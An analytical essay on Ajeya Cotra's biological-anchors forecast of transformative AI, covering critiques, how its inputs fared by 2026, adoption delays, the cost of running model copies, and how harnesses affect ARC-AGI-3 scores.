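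Yudkowsky argues that Moravec needed to know three things and could extrapolate only one of them, the growth of computing power. The other two were how fast people would learn to build minds and how much computing power a mind would take at each stage of that knowledge. Cotra has figures for both: a training requirement for the methods of 2020, and a trend in algorithmic efficiency to cover what people learn afterwards. Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against her only if the brain is a poor guide to the training requirement or a smooth trend is a poor guide to algorithmic progress.

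He gives reasons to doubt that the brain is a good guide to how many operations a mind needs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain must do much in parallel that a chip could do faster and more efficiently in sequence. The brain is also roughly half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. He concludes that someone who really understood minds could build one as powerful as a human's with fewer operations per second than a brain uses.

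Cotra adjusted in the opposite direction because she assumed that human designs would be worse than nature's. But she was asking what researchers could do with a few years and the methods of 2020, while Yudkowsky is asking what the best possible design would need. Both could be right, in which case the brain doesn't set a minimum for the requirement, and new ideas could reduce it much faster than Cotra's trend suggests.

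Karnofsky agrees with many of the criticisms but defends the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasts it with climate models, which try to include every major factor and arrive at a best guess, whereas Cotra leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through a single enormous training run, and expects it to come from a combination of systems that gradually take on broader work. He values the forecast because it shows when computation will be so plentiful that it would be surprising if transformative AI still hadn't been built. By 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford about the largest training runs they could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles.

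Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, but he would be sympathetic to anything from 25% to 75% for 2060. He puts the chance by 2036 at at least 10%, and would have trouble understanding an estimate below 10% or above 50% for that year.

If the method only sets bounds, the transformative model can differ from what developers actually build. It only has to be demanding enough that, once developers can afford to train it, they could probably get a similar impact some other way. This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky about late dates. It helps much less with early dates, such as the 2036 date in Open Philanthropy's main question, because developers could find a cheaper route at any time. Karnofsky's case against expecting transformative AI by 2036 is mostly informal. He points out that long horizons may matter, and that 15 years may be too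 short to assemble the right training data and environments.

### How the inputs had held up by 2026

Scott Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then he thought a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible, and Cotra had already revised hers to 2040 in 2022. To find out which inputs had been wrong, Alexander drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared Davidson's later version of the model with data from Epoch AI.

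Spending and the price of computation had stayed fairly close to Cotra's forecast. She hadn't allowed for developers running their hardware for longer on each training run, which added a little more growth. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was badly wrong. She had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimated that it had improved by about 200% a year. Over six years, efficiency would grow roughly fivefold at the rate she assumed and more than 700-fold at the rate Epoch AI estimated.

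Cotra had warned that this was the part of the forecast she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't directly optimise a model that nobody has trained. Her caution explains only part of the error, since even the rate in the study amounts to just a 68% improvement a year. Alexander thinks the bigger problem was the choice of task. Matching an old image classifier was easy by then, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

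He also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised Cotra for giving the training requirement a wide distribution but using a single forecast each for prices and algorithms. This made the model overconfident and may be one reason it gave so little probability to the early dates that many forecasters now expect.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound apart from one or two bad inputs. That is plausible, but nobody had built a transformative model by 2026, so he compares the prediction with what forecasters believed that year. This comparison tests how fast the supply of computation grew, but it can't show whether Cotra was right about how much computation a transformative model needs.

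Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds but aren't yet artificial general intelligence. But Cotra's horizon is how long training takes to give useful feedback, and a model trained on quick feedback may learn to do much longer tasks. Developers also probably hadn't reached the anchor's estimated requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP. Alexander puts GPT-3's training at about 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and says that effective compute (computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) has since grown 10.7-fold a year. Six years of such growth gives about 10²⁹ FLOP.

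He also argues that the choice of horizon matters little compared with algorithmic progress. Starting from GPT-3 and growing 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach the short-horizon median in about 2028, the medium one in 2031 and the long one in 2035. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected, the dates would be about 2034, 2041 and 2047. Neither rate could last indefinitely, because spending has a limit. While the faster rate lasts, a mistake about which abilities the model needs shifts the date by about seven years at most, compared with thirteen at the slower rate.

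## What the target assumes about deployment

A compute-based forecast estimates a year when some developer could afford to train a transformative model. The economy wouldn't grow any faster until people used the model, and under Cotra's figures they would have very little time to do so.

Cotra writes that a model trained in 2020 would have to make the world economy double by about 2024. If growth rose tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%, doubling would take about two and a half years. If the model was ready at the start of 2020 and the economy had four years to double, growth would have to reach the new rate within about a year and a half. By then, enough firms would have to be using the model for enough of their work to cause that increase.

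She doesn't give an adoption period herself, so this one is inferred from her figures, and it depends on how growth moves from the old rate to the new one. If growth stayed at 3% while firms prepared and then jumped, they would have about 20 months, because ordinary growth would contribute a little of the increase needed. If growth climbed steadily from the first day, it could take about three years and four months to reach the full rate, but it would have to be about 17% a year by the halfway point.

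Cotra's other remarks give similar or shorter periods. She told Filan that the economy would double "within a couple of years". Taken literally, this leaves no time for adoption, since doubling in two years takes growth of 41% a year from the day the developers release the model. For the automated scientist, she allows a couple of years for people to develop and deploy its inventions before growth rises. Adding two and a half years for the doubling gives the middle of 2024.

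Earlier technologies spread much more slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Electric lighting and the family computer each took 30 years to reach half of households. People would have had to adopt electricity 25 times as fast to fit the 38 years from 1882 to 1920 into a year and a half. Even if everything had happened ten times as fast, as in Davidson's thought experiment, the change would have taken nearly four years.

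### Use wherever it would pay

Cotra's definition of transformative AI, in the first part of her report, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. This is a little narrower than "deployed everywhere" in her interview with Filan, because it leaves out any job that a person could do more cheaply than a copy of the model.

It isn't obvious which costs count when deciding whether a model is profitable to use. Suppose a model reads X-rays as well as a radiologist for a tenth of the price, but the law requires a doctor to check every image. If "profitable" means cheaper than the person whose work the model could do, the hospital counts as a user, and Cotra has assumed that the law won't prevent adoption. If it means profitable after paying for everything the law requires, the hospital would save very little and might not count. In this second sense, a government could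 stop a model from being transformative by imposing a large enough fine.

The first meaning fits Cotra's purpose better. She wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train the model, and laws about X-rays don't affect that amount.

Neither meaning specifies how soon people would start using the model. A hospital might take five years to buy a system that would have paid for itself within a month, because the managers have a contract with another supplier or don't believe the sales pitch. The profit condition covers where people would eventually use the model, while the assumption that they would do so almost at once comes from the 2024 date.

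Other work on AI and growth relies on a similar condition. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* considers why growth might reach roughly ten times the rates common in today's frontier economies "once advanced AI systems are widely deployed". How long wide deployment would take is then a separate question.

### Reasons to leave adoption out

Someone who funds work on AI risk may care about a model's abilities even if hardly anyone uses it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a scenario in which developers fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. Rapid improvements in software then produce transformative AI in a world much like today's, where governments and most industries outside software make fairly little use of AI. A forecaster who waited for economic growth to show that such AI had arrived would notice it too late to prepare.

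Leaving adoption out also makes the forecast easier to check and to dispute. Cotra can't predict how a parliament will vote from trends in chip prices. If she had included a guess about legislation in her training requirement, a reader who disagreed with the result wouldn't know whether they disagreed with her assumptions about the brain or about politics. Leaving politics out isn't misleading as long as the reader knows about it.

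The boldest reason is that a very capable model might speed up its own adoption. Factory owners who switched from steam to electricity had to buy motors and rearrange their buildings. A firm that hires a virtual worker needs to give it an account and some instructions, because the worker can use the same email and documents as everyone else. It could also do much of the integration itself, such as rewriting old software and training staff. Once one copy had learned to handle insurance claims, the insurer could put a thousand copies on the job. If established insurers were slow to do this, new ones could undercut them.

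Epoch AI used similar reasoning to build GATE, a model of AI and economic growth. As *on not feeling the agi* summarises it, people will put highly useful AI to many uses, and by default the effects will escalate quickly. GATE's default result is roughly 30% additional economic growth a year, about what Cotra's definition requires.

This argument is good only where adoption is slow because competent people are scarce or expensive. It doesn't apply well to other delays, such as the wait for a licence, which would remain even if a model could write a perfect application in a minute.

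### What could slow adoption

GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social friction, as Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge in their paper. Criticizing this omission, *on not feeling the agi* argues that these frictions are what we should most want to know about if AI doesn't improve explosively. Cotra's target leaves them out too.

Regulation could delay transformative AI by restricting training, so that nobody builds the model when computation becomes affordable, or by restricting use, so that the model exists but has little effect. Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research, and her definition sets aside restrictions on use.

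It's hard to say how strictly governments would regulate a transformative model. They let cars, aeroplanes and computers spread with few rules at first, but they regulate nuclear power and human cloning tightly. A transformative model would probably have to take over a lot of management, which means making many decisions without a person's approval. Voters and officials may object to that more than they objected to computers. If computation is the scarce input, as Cotra's forecast assumes, governments would probably also find AI fairly easy to control, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. But a government that fears a rival will build a transformative model first may not want to slow down.

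If regulation delayed the impact by 20 years, that delay would shift the forecast date more than the choice between short and long horizons does.

Some delay would remain even without regulation. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss an idea from a paper Narayanan had recently co-written, that developers have to test products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents in real conditions to find failures to learn from. As Cotra puts it, this limits the speed of progress because collecting the data takes time and because people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers are still fixing the faults.

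A transformative model would probably avoid some of the obstacles to deployment. Cotra expects it to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, so it might learn a task like making bookings after a few mistakes, where today's software needs thousands. But customers could still be unwilling to try it. Firms would also want to know who pays when the model makes an expensive mistake, and insurers would find it hard to price coverage without a record of past mistakes.

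Physical construction also takes time. A remote worker could design a factory in an afternoon, but people would still have to pour the concrete and wait for it to set. New machines also tend to raise productivity slowly. According to Inference Magazine, the steam engine added 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years and then 0.38% a year for another 20. That comes to about 12% over 40 years, which an economy growing at 30% a year would gain in just over five months. The largest gains from electricity also took 40 years to arrive.

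None of these earlier technologies could help to install itself. Delays in building and licensing seem the most likely to carry over to a transformative model, and delays in reorganising offices seem the least likely.

### When people still do some of the work

Even a model that everyone uses will raise growth less than its speed suggests if it can't do every step of a job. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks. AI takes over steps that used to fill a share *a* of that time and does them *s* times as fast, while the remaining steps take as long as before. The project now takes 100 × (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*) weeks, so research speeds up by a factor of

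1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*).

However fast the AI is, this factor can't exceed 1 / (1 − *a*).

| Share of research time automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Limit however fast the AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If economic growth rose in line with the pace of research, making growth ten times faster would require AI to take over at least 90% of research time. At exactly 90%, the AI would have to finish its share instantly, while at 95% it would have to work 19 times as fast as people. An automated scientist that had to fit fifty years of research into two would need to take over at least 96%.

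A single slow step can therefore limit how much a model speeds up research. If a drug project takes five years and watching patients for side effects takes one of them, research on that drug can't go more than five times as fast, even if the model does everything else in a second.

The example is too pessimistic in some ways. People could run the slow steps in parallel or hire more staff to do them. A clever enough model might need fewer experiments because it chose them better. Growth also doesn't have to come from research, since replacement workers would add to output directly.

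In other ways it's too optimistic. Discoveries may get harder to make as the easy ones run out, in which case ten times as much research would produce less than ten times the growth. Someone also has to turn each discovery into a product that people buy. The human share of the work may also grow. Cotra notes that automating some percentage of the work people did in 2020 would probably reduce employment by substantially less than that percentage, because new technology creates new work. In research, the new work might include checking the model's results, which would then become one of the slow steps.

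The 90% figure is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that the last few tasks a model can't do could matter more than another tenfold increase in its speed.

### Ability and effect so far

By 2025, firms had access to much more capable AI than Cotra had seen when she wrote her report, so their experience gives some idea of how far AI's effects lag behind its capabilities.

In field tests, generative AI has made people more productive at writing, programming and answering call-centre enquiries. But McKinsey, a consultancy, reported in 2025 that more than 80% of firms using it saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings before interest and tax.

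The bottleneck formula is one way to understand this. For example, a software company might spend a third of the time it takes to release a program on writing code. If its programmers start writing code three times as fast and the other steps take as long as before, the company can release only about 29% more programs.

The extra programs may not earn the company much either. Releasing more programs doesn't give people more time to use them, or any reason to prefer them to the ones they already have. More programming skill wouldn't fix that, though a model better at working out what people want might help.

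Profits are an imperfect measure of what AI adds to the economy. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them to lower their prices, passing the gain to their customers. Firms may also have been paying for tools that hadn't yet saved them money. Still, if AI had been making these firms dramatically more productive, it would be surprising for so many of them to see no effect on their earnings.

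McKinsey's figure suggests that AI could help people with particular tasks without visibly affecting most of the firms they worked for, but it is weak evidence about a transformative model. In the imaginary software company, people still have to do the rest of the work of releasing a program, whereas a virtual worker could also test it and write the documentation. Some of the lag probably came from limits of the AI that a transformative model wouldn't share, but the part caused by customers, managers and the law might shrink much less.

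### Why slow growth wouldn't refute the forecast

Cotra's definition requires a transformative model to raise growth only *if* people use it, so someone can always attribute slow growth to low use rather than to the model's limits. Suppose a developer releases a model in 2035 and claims that it is transformative, but five years later the world economy is still growing at 3% a year. That growth rate would be consistent with a model that was never good enough, or with a transformative model that hospitals, banks and ministries hardly used.

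Cotra ran into a small version of this problem in 2022, when she was somewhat surprised that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models. She thought this might mean that the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or that getting economic impact from a capable model was harder than she had believed. The first explanation would suggest that a transformative model was further away, and the second only that its effects might take longer to appear.

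Fast growth wouldn't settle the question either. The Industrial Revolution had many interacting causes, and if growth rose tenfold in the 2040s, economists would probably argue for decades about how much of the rise software caused. And no one can run the experiment the definition describes, because it calls for releasing the model into the economy of 2020.

A better test would be to look at firms that had given the model every task it could do. If those firms produced little more than before, it would be hard to blame slow adoption. But such a firm may still have to wait for suppliers and regulators that haven't adopted the model, so it could gain much less than it would if everyone used it. Small gains would therefore be evidence, but not proof, that the model wasn't transformative.

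The same difficulty affects one of the inputs to Cotra's forecast. She gave almost no weight to the possibility that a transformative model could be trained with as little compute as the largest training runs of 2019, partly because no model had yet had a massive economic impact. She argued that such a model would have very quickly raised the annual value added by machine learning from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. This argument works only if economic impact quickly follows a model's ability to produce it. If adoption takes decades, normal economic growth in 2020 is poor evidence that nobody had trained such a model in 2019.

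Cotra has a second piece of evidence that depends less on adoption. Investors can bid up the price of a company long before its products change the economy, so she would have expected markets to value AI much more highly if a transformative model had been easy to develop. This evidence helps only if investors could recognise such a model before anyone had used it much.

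## What it assumes about the cost of running copies

Even firms ready to use a transformative model immediately might find it too expensive to run. Cotra estimates when a developer could first afford to train the model, which is a one-time cost. But the impact would come from running copies of it, and each copy costs money for every hour it works. The virtual human she described to Filan costs about as much as the worker it could replace, but she doesn't calculate whether the same would be true of a transformative model.

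### What an hour of work would cost

Ajeya Cotra's figures imply that running one copy of the transformative model for 40 hours a week would cost about $750,000 a year at 2020 prices. Her central estimate, based on the human brain, is that the model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, so an hour of work at human speed takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that hour costs $360.

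If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the hourly cost falls below $40 in about eight years and below 10 cents by 2050.

| Year | One copy for an hour | A billion copies for a year, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $360 | $3,200 trillion |
| 2030 | $22.50 | $200 trillion |
| 2040 | $1.40 | $12 trillion |
| 2050 | 9 cents | $0.8 trillion |

The world economy produces somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so nobody could pay for a billion copies at the 2030 price. At the 2050 price, they would cost less than 1% of that output.

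The estimate of the model's size could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A model a hundred times as large would cost about $9 an hour in 2050, which is still less than many people earn. In 2030 it would cost $2,250 an hour, and very few jobs would be worth giving to it.

### When affordable training makes running cheap

Cotra could leave out the running cost if any developer who could afford the training was bound to find the copies cheap. This is true of most of the training runs she considers, because they contain so much experience. An hour of experience during training takes at least as much computation as an hour of work afterwards. If a training run costs *B* dollars and contains *N* hours of experience, an hour of work on the same hardware therefore costs at most

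*B* / *N* dollars.

The worked example for short horizons had 2 × 10¹⁶ subjective seconds of experience, or about 5.6 trillion hours. If a developer paid $800 billion for that training run, an hour of the model's work would cost at most 14 cents. To guarantee that copies cost less than a person paid $20 an hour, an $800 billion training run must contain more than 40 billion hours of experience, or about 4.6 million years. Medium and long horizons involve far more experience than short ones, so they exceed this threshold by even more.

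Karnofsky used Cotra's framework for a similar calculation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposed that a developer created the first human-level system in about 2036 and concluded that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He put that at 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and thought a later date would make the number larger. The worked example gives a similar result, because computation that supplies one model with 600 million years of experience can also run 600 million copies for a year.

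The guarantee fails if a model can learn from very little experience. Suppose researchers in 2020 had found a way to train a model of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second on a billion subjective seconds, about as much as a person experiences by the age of 32. Training would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $100 million. Many companies could have afforded that, but each copy would still have cost $360 an hour to run.

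How algorithms improve therefore matters. If researchers find a way to do the same work with a smaller model, training and running both get cheaper. If they find a way to train a model on less data, only training gets cheaper. Algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra expected. This brings affordable training closer, but it brings cheap copies closer only to the extent that the improvements also reduce the cost of running a model.

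### How many copies the training hardware could run

When training ends, the developer can use its large computing cluster to run copies of the model. A cluster that performs 10³² FLOP in 100 days runs at about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per second. That is enough to run about 1.2 billion copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each, or 1.2 million copies at a thousand times human speed. By the rough calculation for 2050, $800 billion would buy about three times as much computation as this cluster performs in 100 days, so a developer could have a workforce of this size around Cotra's median date.

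A cluster that trains a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days could run only about 120,000 copies of it. Working day and night, the copies would put in as many hours as half a million full-time workers, which is a large workforce for one company but a very small one for the world economy. At 2030 prices, the training run would cost about $6 billion, and each copy would cost $22.50 an hour to run.

A forecaster can therefore ignore the running cost around the median date, but not for the smallest training requirements. Those requirements give transformative AI a chance of arriving early, so they matter most for Open Philanthropy's question about 2036.

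The 120,000 figure assumes a model as large as Cotra's central estimate. The 10²⁸ FLOP is her median for the lifetime anchor, which doesn't specify a model size. Cotra thought this anchor was most likely to be right if a much smaller model, performing 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, would be enough and could train on feedback that came within seconds. The same cluster could then run between 1.2 billion and 12 billion copies. She also considered a large model that learned far more efficiently than existing ones, in which case copies would be scarce. She thought both possibilities were unlikely. A short timeline therefore doesn't always mean that each copy takes a lot of compute to run, but anyone who predicts a short timeline should explain why so little training would be enough.

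The number of copies needed also depends on what they do. To replace workers throughout the economy, developers would need hundreds of millions of copies. Automating science might take far fewer, because one good invention can be used everywhere. A hundred thousand excellent researchers working around the clock could transform the economy if experiments and factories kept up with them. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, which Karnofsky thinks could lead to explosive growth in their number. If a copy earned more than $22.50 an hour, its owner could use the profit to rent more computers.

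Other estimates fall between these extremes. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives a toy example where the training hardware could run the finished model on 40 million inputs a second. Cotra expected a model working at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, so that hardware could run 4 million to 400 million copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a powerful AI whose training resources could run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027. A million such instances would process as much as 10 million to 100 million copies at human speed.

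Developers can also rent hardware that they didn't use for training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarizes an October 2026 estimate by Jason Li that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at the same time if they were based on frontier models, or billions if they were based on efficient open models. Li based his estimate on memory, which Cotra's arithmetic ignores. A chip has to hold the model and the text it is working on, so it can run out of memory before it runs out of computing power. His agents use existing models, and a transformative model might need much more hardware per copy.

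### When ability depends on spending per task

Cotra's measure of computing power assumes that a language model processes a few words in the time a person does. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, often write a great deal before they answer. Suppose a person can answer a question in one minute, and a model needs to write 18,000 words of working to answer it. At three words a second, that is 100 minutes of subjective time. The hourly cost of running the model is the same, but each hour of human work would now take the model 100 hours, which would cost $2,250 in 2030 and about $9 in 2050.

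Reasoning also makes it harder to say when a developer has reached the target. A model might fail at a research problem when given little compute to reason with and solve it when given more. Its ability depends on both the training run and how much someone is willing to spend on each problem. A developer might reach the target earlier than Cotra's method predicts by training a smaller model and letting it work for longer. The first demonstration could then come well before anyone could afford to use the model widely.

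In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 in its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. At that price, a model could have impressive abilities and still not replace many workers.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the cost of using language models changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied archived prices per token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. This captures the cost of long reasoning, which the price per token alone would miss. They then estimated how fast the price fell for models with the same score, focusing on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

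The price of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and nearly twelvefold a year on a set of competition maths problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software engineering, was also close to fivefold, but it came from only 13 data points and was so uncertain that the price might not have fallen at all.

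Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible because the best score kept improving. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of running a model falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

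The rising cost of the best models suggests that the first transformative model could be very expensive to use. Once it existed, the falling price of a given score would be the better guide to how its cost would change, because its ability would be fixed. If its work initially cost 100 times what most employers would pay, a fivefold to tenfold fall in price each year would make it affordable within two or three years. With only the hardware improvements that Cotra assumed, that would take nearly 17 years.

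The faster fall is possible because hardware is only one of its causes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the price about threefold a year, and that growing competition between suppliers reduced it further. Competition can't keep cutting prices for long once profit margins are thin.

A short period of rapid price declines may also be a poor guide to how the cost of running a transformative model would change. The price of reaching the highest GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, but the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. At 1.7-fold a year, a price that was a hundred times too high would take almost nine years to fall far enough.

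Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement in scores came from spending more. Among models with the best score for their price, progress on GPQA-Diamond was about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark constant. The effect was much smaller for maths and software. Among models that had set records on GPQA-Diamond, adjusting for cost made no difference, but there were only seven data points. So it isn't clear that higher spending explains most of the recent progress. To the extent that it does, forecasters who extrapolate scores will predict abilities that are too expensive to use widely.

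### Whether the expense lasts

A rising bill may mean that models are doing more work, not that each task takes more spending. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates the two. An employer expects to pay ten times as much for a ten-hour job as for a one-hour job, and wouldn't conclude that the worker had become more expensive. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably hasn't come from an unsustainable increase in spending.

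People give better models longer tasks at work, which may well explain the rising cost of using models there. It can't explain the rising cost of benchmark records in *The Price of Progress*, because the questions stayed the same.

The research group METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research finds that frontier models attempt tasks of this length for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. It concludes that cost adds no obstacle beyond the limits of what the models can do.

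A 50% success rate makes the comparison less favourable than it sounds. If a computer can check the answers and each new attempt has an even chance of success, a completed task takes two attempts on average, or 6% of the human cost. If a person has to redo every failure, the average rises to 53%, and checking all the work might add another 20%. In that case most of the expense comes from the model's unreliability, so an employer can't judge a model by the price of an attempt, and making each attempt cheaper would save very little. This supports Redwood's conclusion, since reducing the cost requires a more capable model.

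The philosopher Toby Ord is more worried about the cost of running models. He points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over everyone who uses a model, but has to pay again each time the model runs. If training costs $1 billion and people use the model for 100 billion tasks, training adds one cent to the cost of each task. If each task also takes $5 of computation to run, having more customers doesn't reduce that $5. Ord therefore expects running costs to be a significant and lasting burden as developers rely less on larger training runs and more on long reasoning.

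Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a February 2026 reply, accepts much of his analysis but argues that the burden may not last because the cost of any given ability falls quickly. It also questions the evidence on how well reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, improves with more computation. The data are thin, and developers have probably made this training much more efficient since o1 and o3.

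Ord and Epoch AI could both be right about a transformative model. Ord's argument applies to the newest abilities, which would stay expensive as long as developers achieved them by spending more per task. Epoch AI's applies to each ability after it first appears. Cotra's target is a fixed ability, so for her forecast the cost of running copies looks more like a delay of a few years than a permanent obstacle. That delay hardly matters for a date in the 2050s, but matters a good deal if a developer could train the model by 2030.

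Even if running a copy costs a developer very little, customers may have to pay much more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that demand for computation is likely to outgrow supply soon, especially for agents that work with a lot of text. It predicts that the best models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones, which will quickly catch up with today's frontier. A transformative model would make the shortage worse, since nearly every employer would want copies. Until manufacturers had built enough chips, employers might bid the price of a copy up to almost the cost of the worker it could replace.

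## What it assumes about one model and one threshold

In defining her target, Cotra assumes that a single model transforms the economy and that a model becomes transformative at some amount of training. These assumptions are easy to confuse, but either could hold without the other. Fifty specialised programs might transform the economy quite suddenly, once developers finished the last one that the others depended on. A single model might transform it gradually, through a long series of slightly better versions.

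### The case for one large training run

To estimate the cost of training, a forecaster has to decide what developers would be training. Cotra's formula takes one figure for computing power, one for parameters and one for horizon length. The cost is easier to estimate for a single model than for a collection, for which she would also have had to guess how many models there were, how they divided the work and how much they had in common. She told Filan that when Open Philanthropy's staff thought about strategy, they often pictured either one model or a cluster of models with roughly similar designs.

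Epoch AI points out that training one large model also resembles how developers build the leading AI systems. This was still a fair description in 2026. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had both solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

Assuming a single model can also make the forecast too late, but it can't make it too early. Suppose developers will be able to afford a transformative model in 2050. If a collection of smaller models would be enough, transformative AI might come in 2040. If it wouldn't, they can still train the large model in 2050. This is part of what makes the date a "soft upper bound", in Epoch AI's phrase. Missing data could still make the date too early, but that is a separate risk.

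### Many specialised systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual view of very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He preferred to look at how people develop AI and what it does for them. He described AI systems as providing services by performing tasks, and argued that they could gradually automate nearly all human work. Acting as an agent is just one of the services they might offer.

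A drug company in such a world might use one system to propose molecules, another to run the laboratory robots and a third to write the licence application. None of these would meet Cotra's definition, but together they might speed up medicine as much as an automated scientist would. Cotra accepted that specialised models could transform the economy before anyone could afford her single model.

Her formula, in which training computation grows with model size to the power of 1.8, gives a rough idea of how much sooner that might be. Developers could afford a model a tenth as large four or five years earlier, and training ten of them would take about a sixth as much computation as training the general one. Ten different companies could pay for them, so the date depends on the cost of each run.

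That calculation assumes each specialist can be a tenth of the size of the general model. Most jobs require language and some common sense, which each of the ten specialists would have to learn separately. If each specialist had to be half as large as the general model, training all ten would take nearly three times as much computation as training the general one. Training the specialists takes less computation in total only if each is less than about 28% of the general model's size.

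Shorter horizons could save much more computation. If people or ordinary software broke long projects into half-minute steps, each specialist model could train on feedback that came within seconds. A general model that needed feedback over hours would take about a thousand times as much computation to train, a difference that would take seven or eight years to cover at Cotra's pace of growth.

Specialist models are least suited to rare tasks. A task that only a few firms need done provides few examples to learn from and few customers to pay for the training. Many tasks are like this, and they can delay the rest of the work. A general model that learned new jobs as people do could handle them without a separate training run for each. This is a good reason to think that a single general model wouldn't arrive long after a sufficient collection of specialists. Epoch AI says that the effects needn't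 come from a single model, but that assuming they do is arguably still a good proxy for when several models would produce them.

### Whether a model has a fixed ability

A forecast based on training computation assumes that training determines what a model can do, whether developers train one model or fifty. A test from September 2026 shows how much can depend on the software around the model.

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing models. Its tasks are small abstract games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher for using fewer actions. People can solve all the games.

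A language model can't play a game by itself, because it only turns an input into an output. Other software, called a harness, has to give it the state of the game, pass on its moves and select how much of the past to include in the next input. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools the model can use and what information is kept between requests.

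In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's new model in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense conversations that grow too long. ARC Prize repeated the test with different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

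| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning off than in the standard harness at the maximum setting. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

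OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them the same way in its products.

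One could reasonably conclude that Astra showed its real ability in the adapter, and that the standard harness was like an exam in which students forget their working after every question. ARC Prize still prefers the standard harness for comparing models from different developers, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in that harness.

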